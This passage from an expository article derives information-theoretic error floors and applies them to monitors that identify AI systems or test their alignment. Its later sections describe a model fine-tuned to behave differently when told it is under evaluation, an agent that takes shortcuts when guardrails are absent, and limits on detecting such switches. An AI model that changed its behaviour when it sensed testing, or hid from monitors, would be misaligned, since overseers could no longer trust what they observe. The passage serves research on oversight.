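| A, chance of "yes" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| B, chance of "yes" | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| C, chance of "yes" | 70% | 90% | 10% | 30% |

With all four systems equally likely, A carries 1 bit and B and C carry 0.325 bits each. An observer allowed two questions asks A first. A "yes" leaves only systems 1 and 4, which B separates well, and a "no" leaves only systems 2 and 3, which C separates well. Either way, the second answer carries 0.531 bits.

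The correct total is 1.531 bits, so the exact form of Fano's inequality gives an error of at least 7%. This observer errs 10% of the time. Using the starting odds for both questions would wrongly give a total of 1.325 bits and a minimum error of 11%, which is higher than the observer's actual error. The best fixed pair of questions, A with either B or C, leaves an error of 20%.

Adaptivity helps here because the observer reaches the informative question sooner, but the gain can be much larger. Suppose 1,024 candidates form 32 groups of 32. One question reveals the candidate's group. Each group also has its own question, which members answer with their names and everyone else answers "not applicable". At the start, a group's own question carries only 0.36 bits, because the candidate is probably in another group. Once the observer knows the group, that group's question carries 5 bits. An adaptive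 observer therefore needs two questions to be sure of the name, while a fixed list needs 32.

Adaptivity gains little in some other problems, such as group testing, where a laboratory looks for k defective items among p by testing whether pools of items contain any defectives. If noise reverses each result with probability ε, a test gives at most 1 − h(ε) bits of information, whatever the pool. With 10,000 items, 10 of them defective, and 10% noise, identifying the defectives with an error probability of at most 5% takes at least 197 tests, whether or not the laboratory plans them all in advance. Scarlett and Cevher note that when defectives are rare enough, non-adaptive designs attain this kind of bound in the limit of large p, so adaptivity can't improve on them in that limit. In other cases, adaptivity can widen the range of problems for which the bound is known to be attainable, at least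 without noise.

Their treatment of optimization shows how to find C when there are infinitely many possible questions. A searcher wants the lowest point of an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1, whose slope rises at a rate of at least 1. At each point tried, the searcher sees the height and the slope, both with normal noise of variance σ². Two candidates are enough:

½(x − ½ + a)² and ½(x − ½ − a)², with a² = 2ε.

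The two candidate parabolas have lowest points 2a apart, and at every x at least one of them is ε or more above its minimum. Each candidate's slope differs by a at every x from that of the parabola halfway between them, and its height differs by at most about a. One query therefore gives at most 2ε/σ² nats of information, wherever the searcher places it. The two-candidate form of Fano's inequality then shows that reaching an average excess height of δ takes at least σ² ln 2/(40δ) queries, for small δ. Stochastic gradient descent, a standard method that steps downhill along the noisy slopes, needs a number of queries proportional to σ²/δ, which matches the bound up to a constant factor.

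### A reference that ignores the truth

The terms I(V;Y_i|X_i) are often hard to calculate because they involve the distribution of V given a question that the observer chose for complicated reasons. Chen, Foster and colleagues avoid these terms in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) by comparing whole interactions, which they call the interactive Fano method.

From here, Y stands for the entire transcript: questions, answers and final decision. The theorem uses these quantities:

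- V is the true model, drawn from any prior, and it may have infinitely many possible values.
- P_v is the distribution of the transcript when this observer interacts with model v.
- L(V,Y) is the loss, and Δ is the level at which a loss counts as failure.
- Q is any distribution of transcripts that does not depend on V.
- ρ is the probability of a loss below Δ when V comes from the prior and Y comes independently from Q. Chen and colleagues call such transcripts "ghost data".

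For KL divergence, the theorem is that P(L(V,Y) ≥ Δ) ≥ δ for every δ between 0 and 1 − ρ such that

average over V of D(P_V‖Q) < D₂(1 − δ‖ρ).

D₂ and the method of proof come from the one-event argument in the previous section. The one bit kept from each transcript records whether the loss was below Δ. Let s be the probability of success in the real interaction. By the data-processing inequality, D₂(s‖ρ) is at most the average divergence, which is below D₂(1 − δ‖ρ). Since D₂(·‖ρ) increases as its first argument rises from ρ, s is below 1 − δ.

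In other words, an observer can't do much better than someone holding an unrelated transcript unless the real transcripts differ enough from the reference.

A convenient Q is the transcript of the same observer questioning an invented source. The observer chooses questions by the same rule with the real and invented sources, so the probabilities of the questions cancel in the likelihood ratio and only the answers contribute. In the example with questions A, B and C, the invented source can answer every question by a fair coin toss. Each real system then diverges from it by 1 bit on A and 0.531 bits on the second question. With ρ = 1/4, the theorem gives the same 7% floor without requiring the odds after the first answer.

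The method also replaces the classical packing condition, under which no decision may be good for two candidates at once. It allows such overlaps, but they raise ρ.

Chen and colleagues permit any f-divergence, a family that includes KL in both directions and the squared Hellinger distance. The choice of divergence matters a great deal when observers are adaptive. Suppose one of a million options has an average payoff of 1 and the others 0, and every trial adds normal noise with variance 1. An observer makes T trials and then names the good option. Under the invented source, every option has an average payoff of 0, so ρ is one in a million.

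Each trial of the good option adds ½ nat to D(P_V‖Q), and other trials add nothing. This divergence is an average over the real interaction, in which an observer who finds the good option early might spend every remaining trial on it. The simple upper bound on the divergence is therefore T/2. With that bound, the theorem shows only that a success rate of one half requires at least 13 trials.

The reverse divergence D(Q‖P_V) averages over the invented interaction, which has no good option. A good option placed at random gets a millionth of the trials on average, so the divergence is T/2,000,000 nats. A success rate of one half requires a divergence of at least ln 2, which takes about 1.39 million trials. Both bounds are valid, but only the one from the reverse divergence has the right order of magnitude.

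Chen and colleagues also derive a general bound from the first kind of calculation. Suppose every answer diverges by at most C nats from that of some reference source, whatever the question. Let N be the inverse of the best success rate that blind guessing can guarantee against every model, where success means a loss of at most 2Δ. Unless

T ≥ (ln N − 2)/(2C),

some model makes the observer lose at least Δ with probability one half. N is a million in the example. For bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks an option and sees only that option's payoff, they also give a method whose number of trials grows roughly in proportion to N. Finite N is thus the dividing line between problems that some algorithm can learn in finite time and those that none can, but ln N and N are exponentially far apart.

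The theorem provides no rule for choosing Q, the prior or the divergence, and a poor choice gives a useless bound, as the 13 trials show. The theorem also assumes that the true model belongs to a class the analyst can write down.

Zhang and colleagues extend the approach to sources that change during the interaction. Their observer only needs options whose average payoff exceeds a threshold, and is penalized for each shortfall. If the payoffs never change and some option exceeds the threshold, the total expected shortfall can stay below a constant however long the interaction lasts. Even one change at an unknown time makes it grow logarithmically with the number of rounds in the worst case. The proof splits the unknown into two independent parts and reveals one of them after the interaction, too late to influence the questions. It then applies Fano's inequality to the other part. Even when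 payoffs change, the constant bound still holds if one option always stays above the threshold and no good option ever turns bad.

### The average of the worst outcomes

An average loss can hide rare disasters. Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund (2026), in *Generalizing the Fano inequality further*, bound the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. At level α, it is the average loss over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. If the loss is 100 in 5% of cases and otherwise zero, the average is 5, but the CVaR at level 0.9 is 50, because half of the worst tenth of cases cost 100. The definition they use is

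CVaR_α(L) = min over t of [t + E(L − t)₊/(1 − α)],

where E means the average and (L − t)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't.

The interactive Fano method uses a bit that records only whether the loss L was below Δ. Bongole and colleagues need the average of (L − t)₊, so they use a random bit instead. Given L, this bit equals 1 with probability (L − t)₊/L_max, where L_max is the largest possible loss. Its overall probability of being 1 is therefore the average of (L − t)₊ divided by L_max. The data processing inequality applies to this bit as it did to the original one, and confines the real average to an interval around the reference average. The lower end of that interval gives a lower bound on CVaR.

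With the mixture of the real transcripts as Q and information in nats, the result is

CVaR_α(L) ≥ min over t of [t + (L_max/(1 − α)) × (b_t − √(I(V;Y)/2))₊],

where b_t is the average of (L − t)₊/L_max under the reference. If the transcript carries no information about V, the square root vanishes and the bound equals the CVaR of someone who decides without looking.

The four systems with one yes-or-no answer show how loose the bound can be. If the loss is 1 for a wrong name and 0 for a right one, the formula gives a CVaR of at least 0.55 at level 0.9, and replacing the square-root step with an exact calculation raises this to 0.73. The true value is 1, because the best observer errs 55% of the time and so every outcome in the worst tenth is an error. Fano's ordinary lower bound of 43% on the error rate already implies this, so the new bound adds nothing here for a loss that is only right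 or wrong. It is useful for graded losses, where the error rate doesn't determine how bad the worst outcomes are.

The theorem assumes a bounded loss, and the "worst outcomes" are the worst over the prior and the data together. A model that is rare under the prior could still have a much higher CVaR than the bound suggests. Bongole and colleagues don't work out the bound for any particular interactive problem. They leave to future work bandits, tasks in which actions change the state of the environment, and algorithms that would come close to the limit.

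### Sequences without probabilities

All these results assume probabilities for V and for the answers. Merhav's individual-sequence version, introduced earlier, assumes neither but restricts the decoder's memory.

Merhav first proves a version that uses entropy instead of compressed length. He cuts the sent sequence x and the received sequence y into blocks of m symbols and counts how often each pair of blocks occurs. The conditional entropy of these frequencies, divided by m, is Ĥ_m(x|y), the uncertainty per symbol of x given y. The classical inequality applies to each position in the block, and because φ is concave, it also applies to the average over positions.

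The decoder may do any computation within a block, but it carries only one of s internal states from each block to the next. That state can hold at most log₂ s bits about the next sent block. If P̂_e is the fraction of wrongly decoded symbols, then

φ(P̂_e) ≥ Ĥ_m(x|y) − (log₂ s)/m.

For binary symbols in blocks of 10, with an uncertainty of 0.5 bits per symbol, a decoder with a single state, and so no memory between blocks, gets at least 11% of the symbols wrong. With two states, the bound subtracts 0.1 bits from the uncertainty, and the minimum error rate falls to 7.9%. With 32 states, it subtracts all 0.5 bits, and the minimum falls to zero.

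Longer blocks reduce the penalty but require very long sequences. The entropy measured from a million blocks is at most log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, so with blocks of 100 symbols the measured uncertainty can't exceed 0.2 bits per symbol, however random the source is.

The result doesn't cover an observer who chooses questions, because the decoder can't influence the sequence it reads, and in Merhav's channel model the noise is fixed before transmission. It also bounds the share of wrong symbols in one long sequence, not the chance of misidentifying one source among M. It is nearly complete as a limit on communication, since Merhav proves that codes can approach the resulting capacity for a broad class of channels. However, those codes need random bits shared by the sender and receiver, while the upper limit on the rate applies to codes without them. Whether codes without shared randomness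 can approach the same capacity remains open.

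## The error floor for a monitor that must name the AI system it observes

Suppose a company runs several AI systems behind the same chat window, and a monitor, either a person or a program, has to work out from the record of a conversation which system was answering. V is now the system, Y is the record, and V̂ is the name the monitor gives. The record is a long text whose parts depend on one another, so we first need a way to bound how much information it can carry about V.

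### From tokens to a floor

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the prompts x and the earlier tokens y_<t, system v gives each possible next token y_t a probability p_v(y_t|x,y_<t). The rule that n independent answers carry at most n times the information of one doesn't apply to tokens, because each token depends on the earlier ones even when we know the system. We can still add up the information token by token if we compare the systems at each token given the same history.

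Assume that the prompts don't depend on which system is running. They may respond to earlier replies, as in any conversation, as long as the person writing them has no other clue. (If the company sends French speakers only to system 3, the language of the prompt is itself evidence, and the bound has to include it.) The probabilities of the prompts then cancel when we compare systems v and w, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the whole record is

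Σ_t log₂ [p_v(y_t|x,y_<t)/p_w(y_t|x,y_<t)].

Averaging over records from system v gives

D(P_v‖P_w) = Σ_t E_v[D(p_v(·|x,y_<t)‖p_w(·|x,y_<t))],

where E_v is the average over histories that system v produces. The KL divergence between two systems is therefore a sum of expected divergences, one for each token. For example, if at some point one system continues with "but" 70% of the time and "however" 30%, and another does so 75% and 25% of the time, that token contributes 0.009 bits.

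The same sum works when we compare every system with one common reference, such as the mixture. If the expected divergence from the reference, averaged over the systems, is at most c bits at every token, then T tokens carry at most Tc bits about V. For M equally likely systems, Fano's inequality becomes

log₂ M − Tc ≤ h(P_e) + P_e log₂(M − 1).

A monitor that sees only part of the record can't do better than one that sees all of it, so the floor covers both.

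This derivation only combines standard results. A short search in October 2026 found no paper that states such a floor for a deployed monitor, though some state similar bounds. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) combines a packing with Fano's inequality to bound the loss of any rule that turns observations into actions. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) bounds how often a language model can answer correctly when its output carries too little information about the right answer. Neither paper treats the identity of an AI system as the unknown.

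### Sixteen systems and a hundredth of a bit per token

A monitor that must identify one of 16 equally likely systems starts with 4 bits of uncertainty. If each token carries at most 0.01 bits of information about the system's identity, 100 tokens remove at most 1 bit, leaving at least 3. Fano's inequality then requires h(P_e) + P_e log₂ 15 to be at least 3, so the error probability P_e is at least 51%. An error probability of 5% allows only 0.48 bits of remaining uncertainty, so the monitor needs 3.52 bits of information, or at least 352 tokens.

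Even the best possible monitor may need many more tokens. Suppose the evidence arrives as many small, independent hints, every pair of systems is equally far apart, and the noise is roughly normal. The best monitor then errs about 67% of the time after 100 tokens and needs nearly 900 tokens to lower its error rate to 5%.

Whether 0.01 bits per token is realistic depends on how similar the systems are. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimated the divergence between many pairs of open language models. They computed each model's log-probability for 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of training text, then took half the variance of the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. This estimate works well when the models are similar.

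The first two rows of the table concern Pythia, a family of models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. Results are in bits per byte, because different models split text into tokens differently. The last column is calculated separately, assuming 16 equally likely systems with every pair as far apart as the median pair in that row. It gives the amount of text the monitor must observe before the bound permits a 5% error.

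| Models compared | Median divergence, bits per byte | Bytes before the bound permits 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots 1,000 training steps apart, late in training | 0.011 | 342 |
| Same design and data, different random seeds | 0.12 | 32 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 | 10 |
| Before and after compressing the weights to 8 bits | 0.44 | 9 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 | 4 |
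| Two random models of any type | 2.2 | 2 |

A token of English is about four bytes, so 0.01 bits per token is about 0.0025 bits per byte. The systems in the example are therefore closer to one another than neighbouring snapshots of a single training run, which differ by 0.011 bits per byte. Even those snapshots are easy to tell apart for someone who can calculate both models' exact probabilities, because the average text in the study has 972 bytes and so provides nearly 11 bits of evidence, or odds of more than a thousand to one.

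For most of these pairs, then, the error floor disappears within a sentence. A monitor may still need more text than that, since the last column is only a lower limit and real monitors rarely have exact probabilities. The divergences also vary widely around their medians. The divergence caused by fine-tuning has a median of 0.40 but a mean of 1.5, so a few pairs are much further apart than the rest. Kishino and colleagues haven't examined how the figures change with other kinds of text, such as chat replies, which are quite different from the Pile.

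### One revealing prompt in 10,000

An average rate also does not show how the information is spread across prompts. Suppose 16 equally likely systems give the same answers to 9,999 of 10,000 prompts, and the answer to the remaining prompt identifies the system. Users send these prompts at random, and the monitor sees the replies. On average, a reply carries 4/10,000 = 0.0004 bits about the system.

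| Method | Prompts needed for 5% error |
|---|---|
| Fano's inequality, with n times the information in one prompt | at least 8,800 |
| Fano's inequality, with the exact information in n prompts | at least 21,200 |
| Best possible monitor | 29,300 |

The first number is low because the additive bound counts the same information repeatedly. After the revealing prompt has come up once, a second occurrence provides no new information, but the bound adds another 4 bits for it. In 8,800 random prompts, the revealing one comes up 0.88 times on average but has a 41% chance of never coming up. The monitor's true error after 8,800 prompts is 39%.

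The additive bound can't be higher, because it must also cover users who never repeat a prompt. If such a user works through a list of 10,000 different prompts in random order, no information is counted twice, and each prompt adds exactly 0.0004 bits. The best monitor then reaches a 5% error after 9,467 prompts.

The gap between 21,200 and 29,300 comes from Fano's inequality itself. The inequality is exact only when every guess is equally reliable, but here the monitor's record either identifies the system with certainty or gives no information about it. In the terms of Karim and colleagues, applied here to the whole record, the entire gap is Jensen slack. At a 5% error rate, the inequality allows 0.48 bits of remaining uncertainty, while the actual uncertainty is 0.21 bits. The error probability is 15/16 of the chance that the revealing prompt hasn't come up, so a 5% error rate requires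 that chance to fall to 5.3%.

A monitor that knows the revealing prompt and can send it needs one question.

### Systems that behave alike on everything observed

If, without the revealing prompt, each possible record is equally likely under all M systems, the record carries no information about V, and adding more data of the same kind doesn't help. Fano's inequality then requires h(P_e) + P_e log₂(M − 1) to be at least log₂ M, which is possible only at P_e = 1 − 1/M. With 16 systems, the monitor is wrong 93.75% of the time, whether it sees one reply or a billion. Any positive difference per token, however small, would eventually eliminate this floor.

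Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies this case to safety tests. The tester wants to know whether a system is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend in every situation, including those outside the test. The argument has three assumptions:

1. The tester sees behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. A system's behaviour may depend on signs that a test is under way.
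3. At least two different systems behave identically throughout the test and differently elsewhere.

The proof factors the probability of a test record into the probabilities of the tester's moves, the signs of a test that the system receives, and the system's responses to both. These probabilities are the same for the two systems, so the records have the same distribution, and no rule can tell the systems apart better than chance. The theorem covers two systems, for which chance means a 50% error rate. For M such systems, the same reasoning gives an error rate of 1 − 1/M.

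The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the main question is whether such pairs of systems exist. The second assumption makes them easier to imagine because it allows the two systems to respond differently to the same prompt inside and outside the test. Without it, they could differ only in situations the tester never tried, and a larger test might include those.

Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 1,500 examples to output the label "REFUSE" when the instructions said it was under evaluation and "COMPLY" when they said it was deployed. The model chose the right label on every new prompt. When he reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, it chose the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and two thirds of its outputs contained neither label. The switch therefore depended on particular wording, and a tester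 who varied the wording would have seen behaviour that did not appear in the original test.

One objection is that training favours simple solutions, so it is unlikely to produce a model with a hidden switch. Santos-Grueiro replies that ordinary fine-tuning on a small dataset was enough to produce one. But he trained for the switch directly, so his result shows that a model can learn one, not how often one would appear unintentionally. If such models are rare, a tester who assumes that a system has no switch will seldom be wrong, even though the test does not improve the tester's accuracy.

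His simulation of an agent crossing a grid with deadly lava tiles shows how much a monitor's ability to tell agents apart depends on the setting in which it observes them. A safe agent and one that takes shortcuts when guardrails are missing each ran 100,000 episodes with guardrails in place, and failed 9 and 8 times respectively. In another setting, where guardrails were often missing, their failure rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. Suppose these were the exact rates and a monitor saw only whether each episode failed. The best monitor would then need about nine million episodes to tell the two agents apart with a 5% error if guardrails were always present, but only four in the other setting.

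A similar result holds for agents that choose what they believe is best. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has learned the true effects of two treatments on its usual patients. Doctors then want to use it on patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by another drug. Two possible internal models of the disease fit everything observed in the usual patients. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%, so the AI would choose the second. In the other, the rates are 80% and 40%, so it would choose the first. No amount of data on the usual patients shows which treatment the AI would choose.

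Their theorem also covers cases where an AI's behaviour is enough to rule out a choice. Suppose 95% of the usual patients already had the fixed blood pressure, and within that group the treatments succeeded 20% and 80% of the time. In the remaining 5%, anything might happen once the drug changes their blood pressure. The second treatment would succeed for at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of the new patients, and the first for at most 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 24%. Every internal model that fits the data predicts a higher success rate for the second treatment, so an observer can rule out the AI choosing the first. This assumes that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its decisions on the usual patients and always picks the option with the highest expected benefit.

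Santos-Grueiro draws a limited conclusion. He doesn't claim that tests are useless or that good behaviour in a test implies deception, only that it can't by itself identify the system. Changing what the tester observes can break the tie. A new prompt does so if the two systems answer it differently. So can a record S of a system's internal activity, because

I(V;Y,S) = I(V;Y) + I(V;S|Y),

and the last term can be positive when I(V;Y) is zero. He recommends this second route, although he doesn't claim that current tools for reading a model's internal activity are good enough to guarantee anything. The tie also persists if the two systems' internal activity has the same distribution during the test.

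He also derives a bound that helps the tester. A system can behave differently in tests only if something in its input indicates a test. Suppose the system is equally likely to be in a test or in real use, and its input carries I nats of information about which. By the data-processing inequality, its response carries no more than that, so the probability of any given response can differ between tests and real use by at most √(2I). The difference is at most 53 percentage points if the input carries 0.2 bits (0.139 nats), and at most 12 points if it carries 0.01 bits. Making tests resemble real use therefore limits how much any system can change its behaviour between the two, whatever its internal workings. The limit is harder to enforce in long conversations, which offer more clues.

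### Changing the record or the question

The error floor is specific to the record the monitor uses and the question it must answer. The next table changes one thing at a time in the example with 16 systems and at most 0.01 bits per token.

| Task | Floor after 100 tokens | Tokens needed for 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Name the system from the full record | 51% | at least 352 |
| Name the system, but the log keeps only the first half of the record | 66% | at least 704 |
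| Name the system, with prompts that double the limit to 0.02 bits per token | 29% | at least 176 |
| Name only the family, with four families of four systems | 19% | at least 164 |

A truncated log raises the error floor because it gives the monitor less information. A summary made only from the record can do the same, and a very short one imposes its own limit. If the monitor receives only a verdict such as "suspicious" or "normal", it has at most 1 bit of information, so the floor is at least 51% however long the conversation was. Counting gives a much tighter bound here. Two possible verdicts lead to at most two names, so the monitor is right at most 2/16 of the time and wrong at least 87.5% of the time.

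Some real records contain almost as little information. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports that a provider's token count for each prompt does not reliably indicate a model's family.

A monitor that chooses its prompts can lower the error floor by choosing informative ones. The limit per token must then hold for every prompt it might choose, including those chosen based on earlier replies, as with the earlier adaptive bound. In the example with one revealing prompt, the limit becomes 4 bits per prompt instead of the average of 0.0004 bits.

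Naming only the family is easier because the monitor has to learn 2 bits instead of 4. The table gives the most favourable case, in which all the information in the record is about the family. If every family contains the same four writing styles, a monitor could identify the style perfectly from a record and still learn nothing about the family.

Adding candidates that are easy to recognise lowers the average error without making the hard ones easier to identify. For example, *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) reports that simple classifiers can often distinguish models of different sizes almost perfectly by their answers to follow-up questions. Suppose the monitor recognises 12 of the 16 systems without error, while the other four behave exactly alike. The remaining uncertainty is 2 bits in a quarter of cases, or 0.5 bits on average. Fano's inequality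 for all 16 then gives an error floor of 5.2%, well below the true minimum of 18.75%.

Scarlett and Cevher give a conditional form of the inequality that recovers most of this difference. Here, the monitor is also told whether the system is one of the hard four. This information can only help, so a lower bound on the error with it also holds without it. The bound is the probability of a hard case times the error floor within that group. Their simplified formula gives 0.25 × (2 − 1)/log₂ 3 = 15.8%, and the exact form gives 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.75%, which is the true minimum. Someone who cares mainly about the four similar systems can drop the others from the analysis, and the floor becomes 75%.

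### When one system runs 99% of the time

All the floors above assume that the systems are equally likely. If one system instead handles 99% of conversations and the other 15 share the remaining 1%, the monitor starts with only 0.12 bits of uncertainty, and Fano's inequality gives an error floor of 1% when it observes nothing. A monitor that always names the common system has exactly this error rate, but it never detects any of the other 15.

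Average error can even make a useful monitor look worse than a useless one. Take one common system and one rare system that runs 1% of the time. Suppose their records have a divergence of 1 bit, measured from the common system to the rare one, and the monitor may raise a false alarm on at most 1% of the common system's records. The data-processing inequality for a single event limits how often it can raise an alarm when the rare system is running:

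D₂(0.01‖detection rate) ≤ 1 bit,

where D₂ is the divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. The detection rate is therefore at most 53%. Among 10,000 conversations, a monitor that reached this limit would find 53 of the 100 from the rare system and raise 99 false alarms. Its average error would be 1.46%, compared with 1% for a monitor that never raises an alarm.

The 53% limit doesn't depend on how often the rare system runs, so it is more informative about detection than the average error. With more than two systems, we can calculate the error rate for each and take the unweighted average. This is the error probability the monitor would have if all the systems were equally likely. In the example with 16 systems and 100 tokens, it is at least 51%, whichever system is most common in practice. For a monitor that always names the same system, it is 93.75%.

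The choice between these measures depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the company only wants to know which system to bill for a typical conversation, average error may be appropriate. If one of the rare systems is a stolen or altered copy, missing it could do far more harm than a false alarm.

### A floor needs a proven limit on information

The floor is valid only if c is an upper limit on the information per token. An average from a sample of prompts doesn't establish that. If a tester tries 1,000 random prompts on the 16 systems that differ on only one prompt in 10,000, there is a 90% chance of seeing no difference. Treating the information as zero would then give an error floor of 93.75% for records of any length, but the best monitor reaches a 5% error after 29,300 prompts. The divergences in the earlier table have the same weakness because they are estimates for particular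 texts, not proven limits for a live system.

Tsai, Lu and colleagues (2026) explicitly decline to take this step in *Daydreaming*. They consider an observer who makes B calls to an AI agent and must identify which of M hidden skills it is using, where a skill is a set of instructions and files that help the agent with a specialised task. The observer can choose each task after seeing the earlier results, and the agent may remember previous calls. Their bound is the adaptive one given earlier, with B calls in place of n questions. C is now the most information about the skill that any single call could provide, for any task and history.

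Tsai and colleagues don't claim that the bound gives a positive error floor at their budgets of 43 and 96 calls, because that would require a certified upper limit on C. With 16 equally likely skills and 43 calls, that limit would have to be below 0.07 bits per call. A task that separates the skills into two equal groups carries 1 bit, about 14 times as much.

Counting the possible outputs limits how much information an output can give about the system, without any need for estimation. A yes-or-no answer, for example, gives at most 1 bit. In free text with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the limit is 16.6 bits per token, and a single token could in principle reveal the system.

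Similarity between the systems also limits what the monitor can learn. If no next-token probability ever differed by more than a factor of 1.1 between any two systems, each token would carry at most log₂ 1.1 ≈ 0.14 bits about which system produced it. A proof of that condition would have to cover every history, including those that no test has generated.

An operator who can run all the candidate models and calculate exact probabilities may not need Fano's inequality, because simulation can estimate the lowest possible error directly. The operator can simulate 10,000 records of the required length, calculate for each record the probability that each system produced it, and average the probability that the most likely system is the wrong one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the true minimum is at most 1.5 percentage points below the estimate, with 99%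 confidence.

Simulating short records and scaling up the result is much less reliable than simulating full-length ones. In the example with one revealing prompt, the operator could conclude from 10,000 simulated single prompts only that the information per prompt is at most about 0.06 bits above the measured average. That margin is 150 times the true value of 0.0004 bits, so the operator couldn't rule out that the monitor would identify the system after a few dozen prompts. To get a useful answer, the operator has to simulate records as long as the ones the monitor will read, with prompts from the same distribution.

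## What experiments on identifying AI systems show, 2025 and 2026

An error floor for every possible monitor requires an upper limit on the information in the record. Experiments measure only the error rate of one method on one set of systems. Fano's inequality, used in reverse as Karim and colleagues did, turns that error rate into a lower limit on the information. For M equally likely candidates, the limit is

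I(V;Y) ≥ I(V;V̂) ≥ log₂ M − h(P_e) − P_e log₂(M − 1).

### Inferring an agent's values from its actions

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) tested how much of an agent's values an observer can recover from its behaviour. Their agents were copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open language model, playing a text adventure. A prompt gave each agent one of 36 profiles, each pairing one of nine belief systems with one of four motivations. The belief systems came from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which combines lawful, neutral and chaotic with good, neutral and evil. The motivations were wealth, safety, wanderlust and speed.

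Each agent crossed a grid of 100 rooms. Most rooms tested its values, for instance with a corrupt officer who offered it power. Others tested its motivation, as with a golden idol that was valuable but slowed its carrier down. The agent asked a question about each room and then chose an action. After filtering, Starace and Soule had 10,338 episodes and kept 1,559 of them for testing.

The classifiers identified the motivation 98–100% of the time. The best classifier for belief systems, a transformer (the design behind current language models), was right 34.0% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. The guesses carried 1.95 of the 2.00 bits needed to identify the motivation, but only 0.52 of the 3.17 bits needed to identify the belief system.

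Starace and Soule attribute the difference to how directly each trait shows in behaviour. An agent that wants wealth keeps taking valuable things, but an agent that helps a stranger might do so out of duty, compassion, obedience to a rule or a wish for balance. Betrayal and exploitation have fewer explanations. The classifier recognised chaotic evil agents 59.4% of the time and lawful neutral ones only 23.2%. It overused the label "true neutral", which was right only 23% of the time it was applied.

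A guess that carries 0.52 bits about nine equally likely classes leaves 2.65 bits of uncertainty. By Fano's inequality, such a guess must be wrong at least about 55% of the time. The measured error was higher, at 66%, because some labels were more reliable than others and the mistakes followed a pattern. Karim and colleagues separated these two kinds of slack.

Used in reverse, Fano's inequality gives the minimum information that guesses must carry to reach a given accuracy. For the 34.0% accuracy, that minimum is only 0.27 bits, about half of what the guesses carried. Starace and Soule calculated the higher figure from the full table of true and guessed labels. The difference is even larger for the complete profile, which their combined system also named correctly 34.0% of the time. With 36 profiles, that accuracy guarantees 0.86 bits, but the guesses about motivation and belief system together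 carry about 2.5 bits.

### Other models and the limits of role-play

Starace and Soule then had three other models play the same profiles and applied the classifiers without retraining them:

| Model playing the agents | Belief system identified | Motivation identified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, used in training | 34.0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 11.4% | 64% |

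The paper describes accuracy on belief systems as falling to chance. That is true for Llama 3.3-70B, where the classifier labelled 99% of episodes lawful good, but the 21.5% accuracy for Mistral is nearly twice chance. Accuracy also fell unevenly across motivations. The classifier still recognised the desire for wealth at least 98% of the time, but it recognised the desire for safety at most 21% of the time.

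The drop shows that the classifiers had learned how one model plays these characters. It doesn't show that the other models' behaviour contained less information, because nobody trained a classifier on that behaviour. The models wrote differently. Llama 3.3-70B's questions averaged 40 words and Llama 3.1-8B's averaged 14. Another language model, shown a single question, correctly identified which of the four models had asked it in 73% of 60 trials. If that is the true rate, one question carried at least 0.73 bits about which model was playing. The classifier recovered less than 0.73 bits about an agent's belief system from a whole episode.

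The profiles are also instructions, which may not resemble values that a system acquired in training. When a warden offered one chaotic evil agent power over helpless prisoners, the agent reported the abuse to the authorities. The scoring rule gave this action 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the agent's profile. Starace and Soule say such mildness is widespread in their data and probably comes from Llama's safety training. They excluded episodes with average consistency below 0.7, but the 34.0% still depends partly on how Llama interprets a character. They expect lower accuracy against an agent that tries to hide its values.

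### Recovered and available information

Starace and Soule write that they recovered 97% of the "available information" about motivations and 16.3% of that about belief systems. These are shares of the labels' entropy, and the behaviour itself may contain less information than that. What they measured places the information in the behaviour between 1.95 and 2.00 bits for motivations, which nearly settles the matter, and between 0.52 and 3.17 bits for belief systems, which leaves it wide open. (Sampling noise inflates the 0.52 by only about 0.03 bits.)

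The 55% floor therefore applies to guesses that carry 0.52 bits, not to a better classifier, which might extract 1 or 2 bits from the same episodes.

The experiment shows the risk of treating one method's result as a limit. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads an episode step by step, never got beyond about 24% on belief systems, and making them larger didn't help. Raising the share of rooms that tested values from 30% to 81% improved one network's result from 19.2% to 23.0%, and adding the agents' questions didn't change it. The transformer then reached 34.0%. Starace and Soule leave open whether that figure reflects a limit of transformers or of the behaviour itself.

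*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares classifiers on the same texts. The task was to tell which of four language models, none of them yet trained to follow instructions, had written a text. A classifier based on BERT, a language model from 2018, was right 66.0% of the time. By Fano's inequality, the texts must therefore carry at least 0.54 bits of information about which model wrote them. A classifier based on the newer LLM2vec was right 87.3% of the time, which raises that minimum to 1.25 bits. Treating 0.54 bits as all the information in the texts would have implied that no classifier could have an error rate below 34%, but the newer one was wrong only 12.7% of the time.

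### Recognising a model by its writing

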